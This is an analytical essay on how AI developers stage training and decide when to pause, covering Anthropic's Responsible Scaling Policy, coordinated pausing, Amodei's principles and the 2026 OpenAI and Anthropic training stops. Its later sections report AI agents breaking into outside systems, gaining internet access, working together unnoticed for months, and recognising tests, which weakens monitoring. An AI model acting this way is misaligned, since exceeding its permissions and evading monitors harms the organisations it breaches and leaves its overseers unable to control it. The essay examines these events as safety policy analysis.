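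A model can improve in one area and get worse in others. The same mathematics training changed the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma model in opposite directions on many other tasks. Average scores can also miss rare successes. On a planning task called BoxNet, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On a mathematics competition, training raised its single-attempt score but lowered the share of problems it could solve in 1,024 attempts.

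If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts, an interim safety test with 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of revealing it, compared with 64% for a test with 1,024. A developer that plans to stop if a certain ability appears therefore has to run enough attempts to detect it.

### Hardware in tranches

A developer may learn from forecasts that the next model is not worth training only after it has agreed to pay for the chips. In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a plan that seemed to divide this commitment into stages too. They signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of data centres, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (OpenAI, 2025). The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia-OpenAI $100Bn Partnership*, the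 first $10 billion would come upfront, and later payments would follow as each gigawatt came into use.

The condition for each payment was a weak test of whether to continue. A gigawatt of working capacity proves that OpenAI and its partners can build a data centre, but it provides little evidence that the next one will earn back its cost, which depends on the models and on demand. Payment by the gigawatt also gives the recipient a reason to keep building.

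The companies never turned the letter into a contract. In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said it was still only a letter of intent (Roytburg, 2025). In February 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time" (Wu, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 bn in OpenAI was 'never a commitment'*). Later that month, the companies were close to replacing the ten planned instalments with a single purchase of up to $30 billion in shares (Kumar, *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment*). The new arrangement did not oblige OpenAI to buy Nvidia's chips, according to Money.bg (*Nvidia имаше ангажимент за $100 милиарда към OpenAI. Ето как се измъкна*).

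Nvidia had thus kept the option to withdraw and lost little by using it. OpenAI also gained some freedom, since it could buy from other suppliers. In October 2025 it had already agreed to take up to 6 gigawatts of capacity based on chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. But a plan that depends on an investor's later instalments can fail if the investor decides not to pay them.

By August 2026 Nvidia was also supporting OpenAI by backing a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI would lease. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia cut its proposed guarantee from $250 billion to under $120 billion. The final version covered a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). The whole site could provide about 8 gigawatts, with the first 0.8 due by 2028, according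 to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Nvidia limited its support to about half the site, but it still committed up to $105 billion to capacity that will mostly arrive after 2028.

OpenAI also signed a six-year agreement for 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity from the cloud company TensorWave (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). TensorWave will deliver the capacity in steps between early 2027 and early 2028. The best use of compute changed considerably between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were less than two and a half years apart, and this agreement lasts more than twice as long.

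Some buyers pay a smaller amount to reserve a place. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* describes an unnamed cloud company that promised a $200 million advance, partly for a power connection, at a planned 600-megawatt site in Texas before signing a lease. The payment resembles a stage in Dixit and Pindyck's chain of options.

### When the chips are already paid for

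Staged training saves money only if the developer can avoid later costs by stopping. In the earlier investment example, the developer spends 20 on a first stage, runs a perfect test and stops a bad project before paying the remaining 90. Suppose now that h of this amount is for hardware that it has to pay for either way. Stopping then loses 20 + h instead of 20, and the average yield is

½ × 70 + ½ × (−20 − h) = 25 − h/2

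At h = 30 this falls to 10, the same as committing everything at the start. A developer that has signed contracts for a third of its remaining costs therefore gains no financial advantage from staging. At h = 50, stopping a bad project loses 70, as much as finishing it, so the test no longer changes the decision.

The developer can recover some of this if it can rent the chips to someone else. With h at 60, it must recover more than half for staging to be worthwhile again. That would have been easy in late 2026. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports Kress saying that customers were renewing leases on Nvidia's older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. By about then, the price of AI output per token had fallen nearly 60% from its May level, but usage had grown enough to keep the chips in demand.

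Rents may fall when a developer most needs them. If its own model loses to a rival's, as GPT-4.5 may have done, the rival will probably want the chips. But if demand for AI falls generally, many companies will try to rent out spare capacity at the same time and the price will drop. The investor Tomasz Tunguz told Observer that nobody knows how long the current pricing power will last.

A developer that cannot return its chips can still move them from pretraining to RL, or from training to serving customers, and can abandon a model that no longer looks promising. At each decision point it can therefore change which model it builds, but it cannot avoid most of the spending.

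## Stopping points promised in advance: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A developer can also choose its decision points years before it reaches them and announce which results would make it stop. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Adner and Levinthal had concluded that options reasoning suits firms that can set out their reasons for stopping in advance and will act on them. The RSP was an attempt to set out such reasons for frontier AI, which is the first of these two conditions.

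The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level set out the safeguards required for models with certain abilities. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Unlike the most dangerous germs, models at the higher levels didn't exist yet, so Anthropic left those levels to be defined later. It compared the task of defining them to "building the airplane while flying it".

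### Tests at every fourfold increase

Anthropic could keep this promise only if it noticed a dangerous ability in time. It promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and at least every three months. The tests had to include fine-tuning, since an attacker might train a model further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

The policy also had a safety buffer. Anthropic aimed to set its warning thresholds low enough that a model just reaching one would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model just misses the threshold at one test, it may have four times as much effective compute by the next, which leaves only a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 to cover any error in the first test.

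OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The difference is considerable over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI's usual step between whole-numbered generations of GPT:

| Developer | Increase between tests | Tests before a hundredfold increase is complete |
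|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 times | 6 |
| Anthropic | 4 times | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | 2 |

More tests give earlier warning, but each one in the middle of a run needs a decayed or averaged checkpoint.

A model reached ASL-3 for the ability to copy itself and survive without human help if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, and it passed a task by succeeding in one attempt out of ten. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objected that this threshold is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. Anthropic could therefore measure precisely whether a model had reached the threshold without knowing how much risk that model posed.

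### What a compute interval misses

Epoch AI roughly estimates that post-training made up $2 million of GPT-4.5's $202 million total. Spending ten times as much on post-training would raise the total by 9%, to $220 million. A developer would have to spend about 300 times as much on post-training before the total quadrupled and triggered a test. Yet the new RL methods of late 2024 made even small amounts of post-training very productive.

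Effective compute is supposed to adjust for better methods, but a developer that estimates the adjustment from pretraining loss will miss most of what RL adds, because RL improves how a model uses its knowledge more than how well it predicts ordinary text. Better prompts and tools are even harder to count. For example, a model that gains access to a web browser can do new things without any change to its weights.

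The three-month rule was meant to catch such gains. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. This second version kept the fourfold interval but replaced the three months with six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

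The longer limit came at an awkward time, when training methods were changing fastest. At the growth rate that Epoch AI cites, post-training would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to about 32% in six months, but total compute would rise by only 30%, far short of the fourfold trigger.

### A pause with conditions for ending it

Supporters of such policies preferred them to the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The letter asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Supporters thought the letter left too much unclear, including what would allow training to resume. Under a scaling policy, the developer pauses when a test shows a dangerous ability and resumes when its safeguards are good enough. Supporters also thought companies would more readily give up possible future profits than income they already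 had.

The argument assumes that abilities grow gradually enough for tests to catch them. Supporters expected different abilities to improve together, so that several warning signs would appear around the same time. Critics could reply that several dangerous abilities might then arrive together too. They also worried about what a model might be able to do between tests, when it had perhaps three times the compute of the last one tested. Some wanted a moratorium until governments had agreed on acceptable policies.

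Later evidence gives the critics some support. Pachocki describes a model that suddenly began solving open mathematical problems, and a fixed interval handles such jumps badly. His account doesn't show that dangerous abilities emerge as suddenly, but if they did, a safety buffer that assumes gradual progress would offer little protection.

### Pausing together

A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that are building equally dangerous models. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that when tests show a model has sufficiently dangerous abilities, its developer should pause training and notify the other frontier developers, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume only after the first developer had analysed the problem and the necessary precautions were in place.

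Besides pausing training, developers would hold back similar models from release, restrict access to those already in use and stop publishing related research. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, participants would have to agree never to publish the weights of frontier models.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise this:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
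- They sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions.
- They all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests.
- The law requires them to test and pause.

An agreement between competitors to stop work could violate antitrust law, which is one reason to involve an auditor. The paper does not specify how dangerous an ability has to be or which models count as similar. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities, but broad agreement is easy to get while "sufficiently" is undefined.

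Preparation can reduce the cost of a pause. The paper cites advice from Shevlane and colleagues that developers should plan other uses for the idle chips and avoid promising release dates. Preparation matters most to a developer that has already committed to paying for its hardware, since pausing saves little of that money.

### Version 3.0 drops the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* contrasts Version 3.0 with the company's original statement that the safety levels implicitly required a temporary pause in training if scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

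Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do. In the new policy, it argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments no longer made sense in such a competitive market.

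A small example separates the two parts of this argument. Imagine two developers whose safeguards both fall short. If both pause, each loses 2 through delay. If only one pauses, it loses 10 in business and its rival gains 5. Each developer that continues creates a risk of accidents that costs both of them 6 on average. One developer's results are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
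| Developer pauses | −2 | −16 |
| Developer continues | −1 | −12 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is better off continuing, although both would prefer a joint pause to the −12 they get when neither stops. This supports the claim that competition makes pausing alone too damaging for a company.

It does not support the stronger claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe. In the example, a lone pause halves the risk from 12 to 6. It would increase the risk only if the rival became more than twice as dangerous after taking the lead, perhaps because it is less careful or influences how others behave. That is possible, but it depends on how Anthropic's safeguards compare with its rivals', and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.

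The new policy keeps a narrower commitment. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), an unsigned critical article, complains that a pause now requires Anthropic's leaders to decide, roughly, both that the company has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is serious. Under the old rule, a failed test was supposed to be enough to require a pause. Leaders who want to continue can now dispute either condition, and outsiders would find it hard to prove them wrong. In exchange, Version 3.0 offers more disclosure, with a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for external review.

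*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke a contract, but also confirms what critics had said about the original promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July, less than five months after version 3.0.

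Some delays are still possible despite competition. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, though no rule required it to. But a company that delays voluntarily can choose a delay it can bear. The 2023 pledge was meant to hold Anthropic to a pause that it might not want when the time came.

### Perplexity as a common threshold

A joint pause needs a measure that every developer can use. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity alongside other measurements. It comes directly from the cross-entropy loss L:

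perplexity = e^L

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.69, and the model that made the mathematical discoveries had one of about 2.14. Pachocki expects further abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a perplexity of almost exactly 2.

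Pachocki wants developers to have better ways to understand and monitor their models before passing the first of his proposed limits. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He also expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make ordinary safety tests less reliable.

Different companies' figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code, which other developers don't have. Even on a shared text, differences in tokenizers can produce a large gap. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, for a total loss of 200. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. That gap is nearly as large as OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model.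 Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens would remove the gap, but differences in training data would still affect the comparison.

Perplexity also misses most progress outside pretraining, a weakness it shares with the 2023 compute intervals. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress, and it would give developers a reason to stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend more on RL.

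Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, either. A fall in loss from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only a fifteenth if it is 0.40. A small step may therefore be a large gain in ability, so it is hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be.

Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful, though at first mainly for comparing models from the same company. He notes that Anthropic prefers tests of particular abilities but has not named a concrete alternative.

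In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI adopted perplexity, used with other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared thresholds. Altman and Brockman, who co-wrote the statement according to Anews, want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. The statement gives no perplexity figure for that threshold and does not define how much monitorability would be enough, so a developer could accept all of it today without knowing when it would have to stop.

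### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own plan the same day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the law to slow it. His five principles for legislation are:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or deploying one internally.
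- Government agencies or licensed third parties test every frontier model, and the government can block its training or use.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement.
- Companies cannot train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless their safeguards have improved to match.

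The second and fifth principles would turn much of the 2023 policy into law. In the two-developer example, a law binding both companies rules out the cases in which only one pauses. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's warning that one company's defection could endanger the public even if most companies operated safely.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that a significantly more capable model should wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose the first new model takes 120 days to build, and each model then helps build the next in half the time of the last. With a wait of w days, the nth model can join the research after

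240 × (1 − ½ⁿ) + n × w days

| Wait | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | Day 180 | Day 210 |
| 60 days | Day 180 | Day 300 | Day 390 |
| 90 days | Day 210 | Day 360 | Day 480 |
| 9 months | Day 390 | Day 720 | Day 1,020 |

Without a wait, the models in this example arrive faster and faster, and the process runs away before day 240. A 60-day wait keeps new models at least 60 days apart. The calculation overstates the delay because staff would keep working with older models during the wait.

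The nine-month row reflects a rival proposal. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies might limit the models they use for AI research to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would have little effect if self-improvement turned out to be slow, so people who doubt the danger might accept it. Another option in the proposal would require companies to devote, for example, 70% of their compute to serving customers and 25% to published safety research.

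### Too weak or too strong

People who want a ban think Amodei's plan leaves the main danger in place. According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said the proposed waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically. The calculation above partly supports him, since even a 60-day wait eventually allows about six generations a year.

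Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Companies might therefore continue as before with official approval. This objection applies to any threshold that depends on a safety test, including those in the original RSP.

Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. He said the only federal bill the company had backed was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's response to a bill containing Amodei's principles would be a fair test of whether Bullock is right.

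Opponents of regulation fear the power the plan gives to officials. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the argument of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that the regulator becomes a single point of failure and that established companies will write rules that keep out newcomers. He concludes that the government should have less power over AI. The researchers at the AI Futures Project also expect companies to capture the regulator, but they conclude that case-by-case approval is too weak.

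President Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American companies and help China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American developers delayed each generation of models by 90 days and Chinese developers did not, that lead could be gone after two to four generations. Amodei would protect it by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and guarding model weights. The AI Futures Project says slower American progress would also slow China, because the models Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

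The think tank IFP takes a position between these camps. It proposes thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research. Companies that crossed them would have an incentive to move chips and staff to serving customers or making the research safer. IFP warns that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth, and it wants rules that do not penalise the more cautious companies.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects them to try to regulate AI and expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats.

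## Training stopped and delayed in 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies had interrupted training before their chief executives published these proposals. OpenAI stopped part of its RL in the summer of 2026 and stopped again in September. Anthropic paused some of its RL that summer and later postponed the pretraining of its next model.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026 OpenAI learned that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face. On 20 July it shut down a service that its training relied on, then restored it with heavy restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Staff reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical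 capabilities* (2026).

By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it concluded from preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then let Astra run only in the most secure research environments, and many Astra jobs were on hold while staff moved them there, starting with safety work. It also held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, the restart date given in its *Path to Astra*.

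*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued during the pause, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

Before the large run restarted, OpenAI had begun to isolate its research systems more strictly from the internet and from each other. It also extended its monitoring to every RL run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After one of the most serious alarms, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that nothing is wrong. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

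This rule requires the people who want to continue to justify doing so. In the earlier investment example, staging lost its advantage once the developer finished 60% of its failing projects, and stopping by default makes it less likely that a developer will finish so many. The rule will also cause some needless stops, but losing an hour to a false alarm is minor in a run of several weeks.

OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of why it paused. According to Forlini, it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Its framework had also already committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. But in September, OpenAI described the RL pause as its response to the incident. The restrictions on Astra are closer to a planned decision point, because OpenAI had written the threshold down beforehand.

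Even there, OpenAI continued some Astra training and evaluation because it already met the new security requirements. In a letter to three AI companies, Senator Sanders quoted OpenAI's 2025 promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level until strong safeguards were in place. Continuing some of the work may be consistent with that promise, but OpenAI's own staff judged whether the safeguards were strong enough.

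### Where the computing power went

OpenAI published figures on the effects of the Astra restrictions. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the RL work OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages are enough to work out how large the change was overall. Let a be the share that went to Astra-class models before the restrictions. The increase elsewhere equals 85% of the decrease in Astra's share:

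0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

Astra-class models therefore fell from about 25% of the original total to 10%, while the other models rose from 75% to 87% of it. The total fell by only about 2%.

The July shutdown had a larger effect. RL computing fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the hardened systems. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power in Astra-class RL experiments went to testing safety and security improvements.

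Restricting one model can thus change what a developer trains without greatly reducing the total amount of training. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and suggested that debates about the pace of AI should also cover what happens to the freed chips. If researchers use them to improve methods that the next Astra will also use, delaying one model speeds up others.

### The 11 days in September

OpenAI stopped training for a second time on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* groups the incident with other reports of agents exceeding their tasks, some of them on US government websites.

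This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed "internal inference" together with reinforcement learning on 1 October, so it had also suspended internal use. Security testing continued. Teams of AI agents attacked the company's defences, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. Before restarting, it also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems and barred the models from the internet.

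OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were sufficient. It announced on 23 October that it had restarted training 22 days earlier, so the public could not question the evidence beforehand. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

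The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. In August the company had described network controls designed so that no single failure would open a way to the internet. Either those controls did not yet cover the model involved or they were weaker than OpenAI believed. The first pause had therefore been too short or too narrow to fix the problem it was meant to address. However, OpenAI contained the second incident and stopped a wider range of work than it had in the summer.

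### Anthropic's pause and its postponed model

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, which its staff found by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, it disclosed that it had also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the tasks and tools in which a model trains, for several weeks. The two companies were therefore less divided than Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested when it presented Anthropic's mid-August statement as a public split.

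On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted this delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is revising its pretraining data and RL environments. It also checks whether important new training methods are safe and easy to monitor before adopting them. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from the teams for pretraining, RL and running the models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are now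 moving.

Anthropic has separately put general releases of new frontier models on hold until its misuse classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) improve. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this delayed some launches. A developer can therefore stop training without stopping releases, or stop releases without stopping training. The release hold delays income from models that Anthropic has already paid to train, whereas the pretraining delay affects only products that don't exist yet.

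### Stopping midway and starting late

Stopping a run midway loses more completed work than postponing its start, but often only the training done since the last checkpoint.

Beam's RL run, which used 10,500 chips for four weeks, gives a rough idea of how much compute a stop can waste. If Reflection had saved a checkpoint every six hours and stopped just before the next one, it would have lost 63,000 chip-hours of work, less than 1% of the run's total of about 7 million. Leaving the chips idle for two weeks, whether by stopping the run or postponing it, would have wasted 3.5 million chip-hours, half the run's total. In either case, the waste depends mostly on whether the developer finds other work for its chips. If it can reuse 85% of them, two weeks of delay waste about 0.5 million chip-hours.

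A developer loses much more by stopping midway if the checkpoints themselves are suspect. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff said in August that the agents had been working together for months before the break-in. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts the release of another OpenAI model only if it never trained under the same faulty conditions. A developer that applied this standard strictly would have to discard every checkpoint since the fault began, however well the run had otherwise gone.

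Starting late also leaves more choices open. Anthropic can still change its next model's pretraining data and training methods. If a developer changed them halfway through a run, the model would keep much of what it had already learned.

OpenAI's largest RL run is hard to place in either group. In August the company called it a "planned" run that remained on hold, but *Path to Astra* describes restarting a paused run. If training had already begun, OpenAI would have had some completed training to protect.

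### What the stops cost

Neither company has given a figure for what it lost through its delays. In August OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it said the September stop came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it.

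The only outside cost estimate is for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Experts told Fortune that the company probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing for it, which leaves out idle chips and late products. For a rough sense of the scale of the pause itself, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research computing in 2025. At that rate, two weeks of all its research computing would cost about $350 million. The pause affected only part of that work, and OpenAI moved some of the chips to other uses, although its spending has probably grown since 2025.

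The permanent safeguards may eventually set training back more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers, meaning the computing a model needs to produce its output. If a 100-day RL run spends 70% of its computing on inference that needs monitoring, the monitors add 14% to the total, as much computing as another two weeks of training. Every later run of this kind would need the same extra computing.

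METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks, the length of the delay, as it did in twelve weeks the year before. It doesn't lose all of that progress during the delay, because it can keep working on existing models and training methods.

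Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that the delay did the company little financial harm. The shares had been listed for less than two weeks, and The National notes that shares in AI companies had been fluctuating generally.

### From incidents to planned decision points

The events of 2026 are good evidence that an AI developer will stop when it has reason to, which was Adner and Levinthal's second condition. OpenAI stopped valuable work twice within three months, and the first time it was under commercial pressure. According to 刘, its revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

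The first condition, that a firm sets out its reasons in advance, is less well met. Both of OpenAI's stops began when something went wrong, and incidents are an unreliable signal for a review. They come only after a safeguard has failed, and a developer that is lucky or doesn't look closely will get no signal. When a decision point is planned, staff also know what evidence to collect before they reach it.

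In August 2026, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it used smaller runs to gather such evidence before restarting the largest one. On 28 September, while its most capable models were still offline, it published a proposal for safety documentation to be completed before a frontier RL run continues. If OpenAI follows the proposal, each large run will have a decision point even if there has been no incident, though the value of the documentation will depend on who can reject it.

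Anthropic has set a date for a decision on its delay but has not published a standard for making it. Amodei gave weight security and alignment as the reasons for waiting but did not say how much either must improve before the company begins. Outsiders would therefore have little basis for objecting if the company started in January with modest progress or waited until March with better results.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei calls this delay an experiment and says it may grow longer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a small first step towards a speed limit.

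The wait is short for that purpose. In the earlier example of runaway progress, a 14-day wait delays the third model's use in research from day 210 to day 252. Eventually a new model could join the research about every 14 days. The wait may do more good as a chance to test each model before it affects the next. For that to work, the tests have to fit into two weeks, and Anthropic has to be willing to extend the wait if they go badly.

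These stops also differ from those in the investment example, where staging paid off because the developer abandoned bad projects. OpenAI resumed its training both times and Anthropic intends to begin in January, so neither avoided the cost of a failing model. Their pauses have to be justified by making an accident less likely, and most of that benefit may go to people outside the company. For example, if a pause costs $100 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, it is worthwhile when the accident would do more than $10 billion of damage. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the damage would find the pause worthwhile for itself only if the total damage exceeded $100 billion.

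### Whether a short pause matters

Sceptics can point out that OpenAI lost two weeks and then 11 days while its competitors carried on, a contrast PYMNTS drew in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. They can also cite OpenAI's own figures on reallocated computing and the launch of GPT-6 Astra in early September, days after the large run restarted. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September customers were using that model so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

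刘 reports that some Chinese internet users questioned whether the pause was what OpenAI claimed. They asked what evidence outsiders could check, and whether other companies would learn to cite safety as the reason for stopping a disappointing training run. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, and the break-in was real, but outsiders would have trouble telling a pause for safety from a failed run.

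The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that stopping alone can be rational because the danger is so high, and that one company's stop makes it easier for others to follow. The two-developer example from the previous section helps to show when he would be right. There, each developer that continued caused accidents costing both of them 6 on average. Call that cost R, and one developer's results become:

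| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | −2 | −10 − R |
| Developer continues | 5 − R | −2R |

If R is below 7, the developer does better by continuing, whether or not its rival pauses. If R is above 10, it should pause even if its rival continues. Between 7 and 10, each developer should do what the other does, so one company's pause gives its rival a reason to pause too, as Irving claims. People disagree about how large R is. Mowshowitz did not think the danger had reached the point where Irving's conclusion follows, though he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

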